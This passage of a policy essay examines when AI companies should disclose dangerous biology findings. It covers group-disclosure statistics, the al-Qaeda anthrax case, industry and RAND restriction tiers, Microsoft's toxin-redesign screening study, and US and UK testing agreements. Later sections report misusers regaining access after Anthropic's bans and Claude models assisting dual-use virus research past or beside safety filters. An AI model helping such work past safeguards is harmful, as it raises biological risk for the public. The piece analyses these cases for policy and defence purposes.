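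More people may hold the information than the company expects. All sixty biologists in its trial know what the task was. Even if each had only a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to describe it in public, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 45%. Private disclosure therefore also adds risk, because each extra recipient could make the same mistake.

Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Bostrom and colleagues describe how staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. The staff's motive was close to that of people who now want open warnings about AI. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publication did more harm than good, so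 the case shows only that one group can overturn the choices of everyone else.

They suggest several remedies. The holders can pool their evidence and discuss it, although this doesn't help if they disagree about whether to share the evidence at all. Each can demand a stronger case before acting alone, because if the others have all chosen silence, the person who wants to speak is probably mistaken. Or everyone can follow the group's decision even if they still disagree with it. A majority vote works very well in the ten-person example, because the chance that six or more people independently make the same mistake is about three in a million.

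These figures depend heavily on the holders making their errors independently. People who have read the same flawed assessment, or who work for the same employer, will often make the same mistake. If the ten holders' errors coincided completely, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 40% to 5%, the same as for one person, but the vote would be useless because everyone would be wrong together. If no two people ever erred at once, the chance would rise to 50%. The 5% error rate is invented for illustration, so the calculation shows why large groups leak but can't be used to predict how often they will.

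Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice, and an online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission against them. Much that people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to others so strongly that more independence was useful.

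Ellsberg's example applies better to some parts of an AI finding than to others. An employee who revealed that the company had measured a 30-point uplift and planned to release the model anyway would expose a decision the public could judge. If she also published the task, she would help attackers without making the company any more accountable.

### When any reviewer can say no

A rule that lets any one person block publication creates the reverse problem. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a release, and each wrongly objects to harmless work 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the panel blocks harmless work about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5). If blocking required at least three objections, the panel would block harmless work about 6% of the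 time.

Single vetoes do catch more dangerous work. If each reviewer also overlooks a real danger 20% of the time, all five overlook it in only 0.03% of cases, whereas a majority rule lets it through in about 6%. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how many findings are really dangerous. With these figures, when half the findings are dangerous, the single veto is better only if a wrongful release does at least eleven times as much harm as a wrongful block. When one finding in ten is dangerous, a wrongful release has to do nearly 100 times as much harm. Releasing a detailed plan for causing a pandemic would easily be that harmful, but releasing the size of a measured uplift might not be, so it makes little sense to give every reviewer a veto over both.

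If the reviewers all make the same mistakes, they block 20% of harmless work and miss 20% of real dangers under either rule, so the extra reviewers add nothing. A small group of people with similar backgrounds would therefore make a poor review panel.

Secrecy can also prevent the conversations in which people notice a danger. Crawford and colleagues recall that in 1972 a graduate student mentioned that her laboratory was considering putting bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard of this and warned the student's supervisor, Paul Berg, about a risk the laboratory had not fully thought through. Two years later, American microbiologists agreed to pause some research of this kind until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues praise the pause as a collective decision that avoided the curse, but the scientists could not have made it if each laboratory had kept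 its plans to itself.

### Do warnings give attackers ideas?

The best-known evidence for attention hazard comes from a computer that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul in 2001. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper paid a looter $1,100 for it and said that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic. One file was a message about chemical and biological weapons, "apparently" written by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy.

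René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote a longer version in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri was telling Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander, about a book he had been reading. He said al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

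Later accounts disagree about when the programme began. The message is dated 15 April 1999, and Pita and Gunaratna write that al-Zawahiri and Atef started the programme that May. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* also places the start around 1999. Atanda and colleagues give 2001, although they cite Pita and Gunaratna's article. They may have confused the year the programme began with the year the files became known. The Wall Street Journal first reported the message on 31 December 2001, and Pita and Gunaratna quote its text from a September 2004 magazine article.

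Nobody knows which warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. In WNYC Studios' radio piece *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), Peter Klein, a producer of *60 Minutes*, said he thought the "enemy" was journalists like himself who covered bioterrorism. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. If he was right, an attack that no government could have hidden had already drawn the group's attention.

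Al-Qaeda had wanted other weapons of mass destruction before it turned to biology. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. According to The New York Review of Books, a witness at the trial over the 1998 embassy bombings described going with al-Qaeda members to a part of Khartoum where someone had allegedly made chemical weapons. The Jamestown Foundation's account suggests that frustration with stalled nuclear work may have pushed the group towards biology.

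*Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999), a newspaper report published six weeks before the message, is harder to reconcile with it. A group that already had biological weapons would have had little reason to start looking for a specialist, as al-Zawahiri proposed in April. The report was based on confessions by defendants before an Egyptian military court, which are weak evidence. Al-Zawahiri's message does refer to an earlier discussion about finding a specialist, so the leaders' interest began before he wrote it.

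So the message is good evidence that one senior leader believed enemy warnings had brought these weapons to al-Qaeda's notice. Bakerlee and Alexanian go further, writing that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons and began pursuing them only because of the warnings. Al-Zawahiri didn't claim that much, and nobody can know whether the group would have found the idea anyway. The warnings also didn't bring the group close to an attack. Pita and Gunaratna put the programme's initial budget at only $2,000 to $4,000, and al-Zawahiri dismissed its first scientist in 2000 after disappointing results.

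The claim that such weapons were easy to make caught al-Zawahiri's attention, but his own programme's failures suggest that it was exaggerated. An exaggerated warning can therefore both attract attackers and mislead lawmakers. Crawford and colleagues describe another problem with weak warnings, idea inoculation, in which people who first hear a good argument in a bad form may dismiss a better version later.

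Other groups pursued biological weapons with no known prompting of this kind. Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, four years before Cohen's broadcast, and failed despite having ample money and equipment. The Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, poisoned people with salmonella in the 1980s. Crawford and colleagues use that case to show the danger of silence, because investigators discovered the source only after one of the cult's leaders spoke out publicly and asked for an inquiry. Attackers therefore don't need official warnings to get the idea, though other public information may have given it to these two groups. The record is probably incomplete in both directions, since few attackers write down where an idea came from, and it doesn't include people who might have attacked but never had the idea.

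### What another warning adds in 2026

A general warning that AI may help people make biological weapons now adds little attention hazard. The heads of the largest AI companies endorsed that claim in June 2026, and newspapers around the world have repeated it. The COVID-19 pandemic had already shown how much damage a virus can do, and al-Qaeda commented on this. Harmouch describes several al-Qaeda publications from 2022 and 2023 that urge followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction, so the group did not need an AI company to suggest the idea.

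Further publicity still adds some hazard. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the enemy had repeatedly expressed its concern, so repetition may have mattered, and each new round of headlines could reach someone who had never considered the idea. A company can reduce this risk by reporting the limits of its finding as prominently as the alarming part. For example, a report that AI helped trained biologists past one step, by an uncertain margin, is more useful to a legislator and less encouraging to an amateur than a bare claim that AI doubled the success rate, which suggests that an attack has become easy.

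Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend similar limits. They consider it generally safe to discuss how well chatbots can provide information about classic biological weapons, including the published methods for measuring this. They are warier of information about a chatbot's ability to think up new weapons. They would also let people say that some DNA suppliers fail to screen orders, but would not circulate a list of those suppliers. Their advice dates from May 2024, when AI models were much weaker, so findings about current models may need more care than they advised.

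Naming an AI model with weak safeguards is like naming the suppliers. An attacker can try several chatbots, but this takes time, and each attempt may alert a company that monitors its users. A public report that one model answers dangerous questions lets him avoid both the search and the risk of detection. Once the developer fixes the model, the report loses most of its usefulness to him, unless people have already downloaded the model and old copies still circulate.

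Publishing an overlooked route to a weapon carries the greatest attention hazard, because attackers may never have thought of it. Headlines about AI and bioweapons don't reduce this danger, since they don't tell attackers which of many possibilities to pursue. They may even make the missing idea more valuable by prompting more people to look for it. If a vaccine developer or a DNA supplier can block the route, the company can tell them first and reconsider publication once the defence is in place. If nobody can block it, publication would alert attackers to a route that defenders have no way to stop.

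## How restriction rules are applied to AI findings

A company that agrees a finding should be restricted still has to decide which parts to hold back, and from whom. Two voluntary schemes can help. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of large AI developers, wrote one specifically for biological tests of AI models. Researchers at RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, wrote the other to decide which of their own results to publish.

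### Three tiers for test results

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of an evaluation into three tiers by who may see them. It drew the tiers from discussions with experts and describes them as its member firms' preliminary thinking, so the companies that will apply the rules also helped shape them. As a precaution, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

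The public tier holds most of what an outsider needs to judge a test. A company would publish the question it asked, the general field of biology, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the models it tested and how it calculated the results. It would also publish the main findings, including how well people did without a model, and the study's limitations, such as low statistical power. It could add a harmless sample task.

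A trusted network would receive the full threat model, detailed test methods and a detailed interpretation of the results. This network includes relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and outside organisations that help these groups share information. Its members would also learn what testers did to improve the model's performance before the test, for example through further training. Many experts wanted companies to publish this too, because a score is hard to interpret without it, but the Forum found too little agreement. The Forum suggests that companies could publish the number of hours testers spent and keep the techniques within the network.

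The private tier is for information that the Forum considers too dangerous to share even within a trusted network. It includes specific weaknesses in a model, private test datasets and the training data that made a model better at biology tests. Only people who need the information to guard against the risk would see it, such as the developer, the evaluator and, in some cases, national security bodies. A company could share a weakness more widely once it had fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. The deadline gives the developer a reason to fix the weakness quickly.

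### When the result changes the tier

These placements are only defaults. Eight of the eighteen kinds of information on the Frontier Model Forum's list, including the model's name, the sample tasks, the main findings and the threat model, can change tier depending on the result. For example, a company would normally publish its main findings but might hold back one that confirmed a specific new biological threat. It would share most threat models with the trusted network but keep a threat model for a very large attack mostly private. Some information can also move to a wider audience. The network may hear that someone has found a way to exploit a model, as long as nobody names the model or the method.

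The Forum's advice on naming models conflicts when a company finds an exploitable weakness in a model already on sale, if that weakness could significantly increase biological risk. The Forum recommends naming a publicly available model, even though this may add some hazard, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem. But it advises against naming a model if the test found a weakness of this kind. The better reading is probably that the company should stay silent until it has fixed the weakness, because the Forum also tells companies not to publish findings that point to an exploitable weakness before fixing it.

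Restriction rules that depend on a test's result can reveal that result. If a company names its model and publishes its scores after every reassuring test, but publishes only a risk level for the next model, attackers and journalists can guess that the result was worrying. The company can reduce this problem by committing to publish a few facts, such as the risk level and the size of the trial, whatever the result.

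### Claims that a model lacks an ability

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think companies should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they find that it has one. If the ability is absent, the details of the test should be less useful to an attacker. Outsiders also need to check the claim, because the company is using it as evidence that the model is safe. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general findings, such as the overall level of risk.

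Outside checks matter because a small trial can easily miss a large effect. Suppose a model doubles the success rate on a task from 30% to 60%, and a company tests it on eight people, four with the model and four without. The group with the model will do no better than the other group about 29% of the time. If the company then announced "no uplift", it would be wrong, and readers would have little reason to suspect the error unless they knew how few people took part.

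The claim that the details of a reassuring test are harmless is weaker. If a task is built around the point where would-be attackers get stuck, publishing it reveals that point whether or not the model passes, and the next model may pass. The argument therefore supports publishing the test's scores, sample size and analysis, but not necessarily its tasks.

Under this approach, lawmakers would see detailed evidence about the models that companies consider safe, but little more than a risk rating for the models most likely to need legislation.

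### What Anthropic published about Claude

AI companies usually report biology tests in a system card, a document they release with a new model, and sometimes explain the results elsewhere. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) discusses tests of its Claude models, and the company's choices about what to disclose roughly match the Forum's tiers.

Anthropic published the main results and the outline of each test. Within a year, its models went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on questions about solving problems in virology laboratories. In the planning trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially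 Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures.

The post does not include the plans or the marking scheme, which would show an attacker what experts consider essential. It does include less alarming evidence from a 2024 pilot, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift but warned that the trial was very small and provided no strong evidence either way. Everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people had thought. But the written account of the planning trials, which support the more worrying conclusion, doesn't give the number of participants. That number belongs in the public tier because readers need it to judge how much the higher scores mean.

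Anthropic's conclusion falls between the two cases that the Forum discusses. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, but it did not find that the model could do so. It added safeguards as a precaution. The imaginary company's uncertain result puts it in a similar position. The Forum does not explain how open a company should be when a test result is uncertain.

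### RAND's scores and risk groups

The Meselson Center's scheme covers any biosecurity research that might produce hazardous information, including work on AI. Atanda and colleagues want the assessment to start before the research does, so the project leader fills in a ten-question form while preparing the proposal. The form usually takes less than half an hour. If the project might create an information hazard, the leader describes who could exploit it, how severe the harm would be and how the team could reduce the risk. The leader also describes the benefits people would lose if the centre cancelled the work or restricted its results.

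If the project goes ahead, its leader completes a second form with sixteen questions within eight weeks, and no later than the project's midpoint. By then the team should have a better idea of what it may discover. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards.

Four answers on the second form rate the likelihood of harm from 1 (almost no chance or very unlikely) to 5 (very likely or almost certain), on a scale adapted from one that US intelligence agencies use. Another four, from a section on managing the consequences, rate the impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages each set of four, converts the averages into what RAND calls "anchored" scores, and finds the matching square on a five-by-five grid. The square determines the risk group, and each group has a recommended action.

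| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish the results without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need to know them |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

In RAND's example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. This puts it in the intermediate group, so the researchers may publish their results, but without the methods or any sensitive datasets. The centre's managers use the risk group as their main guide but can overrule it. For difficult cases, they can consult a review board that includes outside experts, but the managers make the final decision.

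The grid is least reliable for unlikely disasters. Atanda and colleagues warn that a single square can include probabilities of both 0.01% and 1%. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher one, yet both cases receive the same recommendation. They advise reviewers to calculate the expected harm of unlikely but severe events directly and compare it with that of other rare catastrophes. Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is about such events, so reviewers may need this calculation more often than the grid.

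Averaging can also hide a danger. Three answers of 1 and one of 5 average 2, as do four answers of 2, but the single 5 may be the main reason to worry. The conversion to anchored scores would have to correct for this.

The most severe action, cancelling the work, suits a laboratory better than an AI company. Cancelling an experiment that would make a virus more dangerous prevents that virus from being created, but cancelling a test of a finished AI model leaves the model just as capable and the company knowing less about it. The company could decide not to release the model, but Atanda and colleagues limited their scheme to information and left decisions about products to others.

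### The imaginary finding under both schemes

Under the Forum's tiers, the imaginary company could publish most of its headline result, including the trial's size and design and the measured uplift with its wide margin of error. It could withhold the model's name before the release if the name would help attackers. The task would go to the trusted network or stay private because it resembles a real step in making a weapon. The threat model would also go to the network, unless the possible attack was so large that the company kept the model mostly private. Details of any fault in the safeguards would stay with the developer and a few others until engineers had fixed the fault.

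Under RAND's scheme, the company would similarly publish the result without the methods or sensitive data if reviewers gave the finding the scores in RAND's example. Reviewers who thought misuse very unlikely but potentially catastrophic would choose a different square, but Atanda and colleagues indicate that such cases can also fall into the intermediate group. Reviewers with very different views of the danger could therefore give the company the same advice.

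Both schemes let the company publish the headline result and hold back the task, but they treat methods differently. The methods section of a virology paper may be close to a recipe, so removing it makes sense. In an AI trial, the methods also include the sample size and the comparison with a search engine, so removing the whole section would deprive lawmakers of harmless facts they need to judge the result. The Forum avoids this by separating general methods from detailed ones. RAND mentions methods only as an example of hazardous information, so the company could make the same distinction under RAND's scheme.

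The company would also have to decide whether to score a finding as a whole or in parts. RAND's example gives one pair of scores to a whole study, but the parts of an AI finding carry very different risks. If reviewers scored the threat model separately, it would probably fall in a higher group than the headline result, and the company might then share it only with people who need it.

Neither scheme covers the suspicious accounts, because the Forum's covers evaluations and RAND's covers research projects, while the company learned about the accounts by monitoring its customers. The company would need other rules to decide whether to give investigators the users' names and how to protect legitimate researchers among them.

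The biggest gap concerns sharing with government. The Frontier Model Forum refers to "relevant government agencies" and "relevant national security groups" without saying which agencies should receive which information. RAND would share high-risk results with "select audiences" on a need-to-know basis. But a health agency choosing treatments to stockpile, a civilian institute repeating the test and a defence agency studying foreign weapons programmes could all claim to need the threat model. The choice between them matters more because, as one of RAND's experts pointed out, information is very hard to control once the government has it.

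Neither scheme lists legislators as recipients, so members of a congressional committee will see only what the public sees unless the company treats the committee as a relevant agency.

### How Microsoft published a dangerous result

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft faced this choice. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign a well-known toxic protein so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised it. Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, and another large supplier tested thousands of the redesigned versions, and their software missed them. Horvitz said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the team then quietly shared a paper on the finding with a few trusted people, some of them in government. One was the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council. The Tech's *Preventing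 the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that he came to a workshop holding the paper and told Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it.

The team followed the common cybersecurity practice of keeping a new flaw secret until engineers have fixed it. Wittmann recalled that the main screening systems had a fix for the original problem within a week or two. The team then tested the software on redesigned versions of 72 proteins and improved it further. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with partners. In about July 2024 the team told an industry consortium of more than forty companies and organisations about the flaw and where to get the updated software.

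WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the more than 75,000 variants the AI tools had produced. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

Deciding what to publish took much longer than fixing the software. The team wrote its first paper within a month and expanded it within two. Wittmann said the team then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what the paper should contain. Government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the information, and others thought the possible consequences were too severe for anyone ever to share it.

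The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) summarises a workshop at which James Diggans, who set up Twist's biosecurity programme, described an early review. He found that each reviewer's opinion reflected their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. In practice each reviewer had a veto, and even a small panel with vetoes is likely to block harmless material. Experiments could not settle the reviewers' disagreements, because nobody was going to make the proteins under review to test whether they worked as weapons. Diggans wanted scientists to agree on formal norms for what counts as a significant information hazard.

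By contrast, another speaker, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, said the outside experts who assessed the company's work agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, which Sofroniew thought might explain the agreement. But that instruction may have made agreement easier simply by excluding the unlikely catastrophes over which reviewers disagree most, so the experts could still have missed the greatest danger.

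Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues released a cautious version of their study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. When they submitted a paper to the journal Science, the reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce, while Horvitz mentioned only the reviewers' requests. The team, however, wanted to prevent attackers from reproducing the work.

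The researchers found a compromise partly by asking whether publishing each piece of data would make misuse any easier, given what was already available. Tessa Alexanian, of the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), said this comparison allowed them to publish more. The final version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), restored a lot of information that the earlier one had left out. Some scientists who had signed commitments on responsible biological design told Alexanian that even the earlier version was more convincing than other papers on AI and biosecurity because it included data.

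### Who can see the withheld data

IBBIS now controls access to the material that Science did not publish. Alexanian described three tiers of this material, ranked by how much work they might save an attacker. The least sensitive tier contains the redesigned protein sequences. The next also records whether the screening software caught each sequence, and the most sensitive contains the computer code for the whole process.

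Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign agreements that bar them from disclosing the data. Alexanian expects most applicants with a recognised institution and a relevant purpose to qualify. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons, which they can challenge. The rules also allow IBBIS to release the data if the danger declines, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft says it provided an endowment to fund the system permanently, and believes Science is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

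This arrangement lets independent scientists check a claim without putting all the evidence online. An AI company could share the task and marking scheme from its trial in a similar way. The committee can check an applicant's background before granting access, but afterwards it relies largely on the applicant to keep the agreement.

Eighteen months of debate would be a serious problem for an AI company. Microsoft's team could wait because suppliers were already using the improved software. The imaginary company plans to release its model within weeks and might replace it several times before the debate ended.

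The team also had advantages that others may lack. It wanted to publish in Science, so the journal's reviewers could demand more evidence, and Microsoft could pay for the system that supplied that evidence. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the National Academies workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about journals and just post their work online. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) said managed access would be too expensive for independent academics and small start-ups to afford, and argued that governments should help pay for it.

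Some biosecurity researchers want to restrict access to AI tools as well as findings about them. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts how deadly or contagious a new virus is. Vaccine developers could use it to prepare, but an attacker could use it to design a more harmful variant. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from a University of Virginia researcher, discusses this framework and a separate proposal to sort biological data into security levels.

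The same blogger praises both proposals but sees a possible drawback in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the data proposal might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of how its mutations affected antibodies. Vaccine developers needed this kind of information quickly, so a committee that took weeks to approve each request could have delayed their work.

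## The case for giving security agencies the details

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers and RAND's risk groups both leave open which government bodies should receive a dangerous finding. Some people would send the full details to security agencies, because only those agencies have secret information about who is trying to make biological weapons. A company can measure how much its model helps with a hard step, but it usually can't tell whether anyone dangerous is stuck on that step.

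### What an agency can add to a company's evidence

The imaginary company built its trial around a step that its own experts considered difficult, so its threat model is an educated guess. The trial's results can't show whether a foreign weapons programme is stuck at that step, but an intelligence agency may know. It may know that the programme solved the problem long ago, which would make the 30-point uplift much less important for that programme. Or it may know that the programme keeps failing there, in which case the company should probably delay the release.

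To make this comparison, the agency needs the sensitive parts of the finding. If it hears only that a model gave "significant uplift on a weapons-related task", it has nothing to match against its files. It has to know which step the task represents and how the model helped people complete it.

The agency could also help the company narrow down the suspicious accounts. Suppose 1,000 accounts have asked about the step, and two belong to members of a weapons programme. The company's reviewers flag both, along with 98 legitimate researchers, so 2% of the people they flag are dangerous. The agency checks the hundred names against its records. If it recognises both programme members and wrongly links one in fifty of the others to a programme, about four names remain, two of them programme members.

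These invented figures make the agency's check look better than it would be, because its real records would have gaps. They also hold only if the agency knows something the company doesn't. If the company and the agency both flag people mainly for working at a particular institute, the second check adds very little.

Governments also have more ways to act on what they learn than AI companies do. A company can ban an account, but that alerts the user, who may open another. Investigators can trace purchases, ask an allied country for help or warn a DNA supplier privately, and health officials can start work on a treatment. Investigators might prefer to leave the account open and watch it, although the company would then be knowingly serving someone it suspects.

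A Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a RAND report that found attackers have a significant advantage in biology, because they can try repeatedly while the authorities have to deal with every threat. On this view, defenders can't prepare equally well for everything, so a developer that withholds the details leaves them to guess which threats to tackle first.

### American testing agreements

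The US tests AI models for biological risk mainly through CAISI, a civilian body. The trade publication MeriTalk dates CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 and had renegotiated the earlier agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and says the testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

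CAISI receives access to the model itself, often before release. Developers frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government experts could in principle use a task based on intelligence about a real weapons programme.

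Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST says evaluators from across government may join the tests and regularly give feedback through this group. Sensitive results can therefore reach security agencies even though the company deals with a civilian office.

NIST's announcement does not list the taskforce's members or mention the Energy Department's nuclear security laboratories, which have long experience of secret weapons research. The website Tech Jack Solutions lists one of them, Lawrence Livermore, as a reported partner in an OpenAI biodefence programme, but says nobody has independently confirmed the list. Even if the report is correct, it shows only that the laboratory may use an OpenAI model for defensive research, not that it tests models for dangerous abilities.

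NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, but it did not say in its announcement that developers must hand over the results of their own tests. The imaginary company could apparently give CAISI its new model without mentioning the trial with sixty biologists. Government testers would then have a few weeks to find the same problem themselves, and they might not choose the right task.

The channel also depends on good relations between companies and the government. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing, and that the administration had pushed out a new director after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated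 its agreement with CAISI, which suggests that a civilian channel can survive a company's dispute with the Pentagon.

### The June order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave an intelligence agency a formal role in testing AI models before release, but only for their hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence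 or approval.

Biology does not appear in the order, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the scheme. If a model did qualify, officials might want to test its biological abilities too. The order does not settle whether they could, and it allows limits on how the government uses its access. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the White House had completed the framework. It had still not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check what the final version covered.

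Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary promises. Each company promises to monitor its models for biological and other dangers, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and submit to outside scrutiny. Trump called this "self-policing". The accord may still have some force. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out that commitments like these can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

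In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force. Having an intelligence chief in charge might make it easier to combine companies' findings with secret information. However, the force's first public task is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due 120 days after the announcement, around the beginning of February 2027.

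In July, six House members from both parties proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. A separate bill would let federal authorities halt an AI model.

Panjabi argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough. Voluntary reporting is least reliable when it matters most, because a company that gets an alarming result just before a profitable launch has the strongest reason to keep quiet. But a duty to report dangerous findings could lead companies to run fewer tests. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring the tests as well as the reports.

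### British arrangements

Davis Wright Tremaine says the Biden administration set up the American testing system to mirror bodies such as UK AISI, which also relies on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government text reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, lists what AI companies have promised Britain's new lab. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and credits for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind plans to collaborate on research and will "look to provide" access to its models.

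These commitments are also voluntary. The lab will work with the country's national biosecurity centres, but a company could fully honour a promise of model access without reporting dangerous findings from its own trials.

### Five cases from Anthropic

A company may already hold evidence about real users that a security agency would want. Anthropic's threat assessment *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers eight months of misuse of its Claude models. The users in its five biological cases were working scientists. Anthropic believes no private firm had made such evidence public before.

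The first case began in May, when an automated safety filter blocked every request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and resist the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This combination still worried Anthropic enough to investigate. It traced the requests to a commercial platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many of them were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

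Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days. Anthropic watched the renewed activity, learned that Claude was helping to edit the project's research documents, and inferred that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

A second researcher used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how a dangerous virus adapts to mammals. The plan was at a very early stage, and the researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. Even so, Anthropic saw the case as evidence of an active laboratory programme that could produce the knowledge and materials for a more dangerous virus.

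In the third case, the much more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. It supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The research was dual use, and the filter did not block it.

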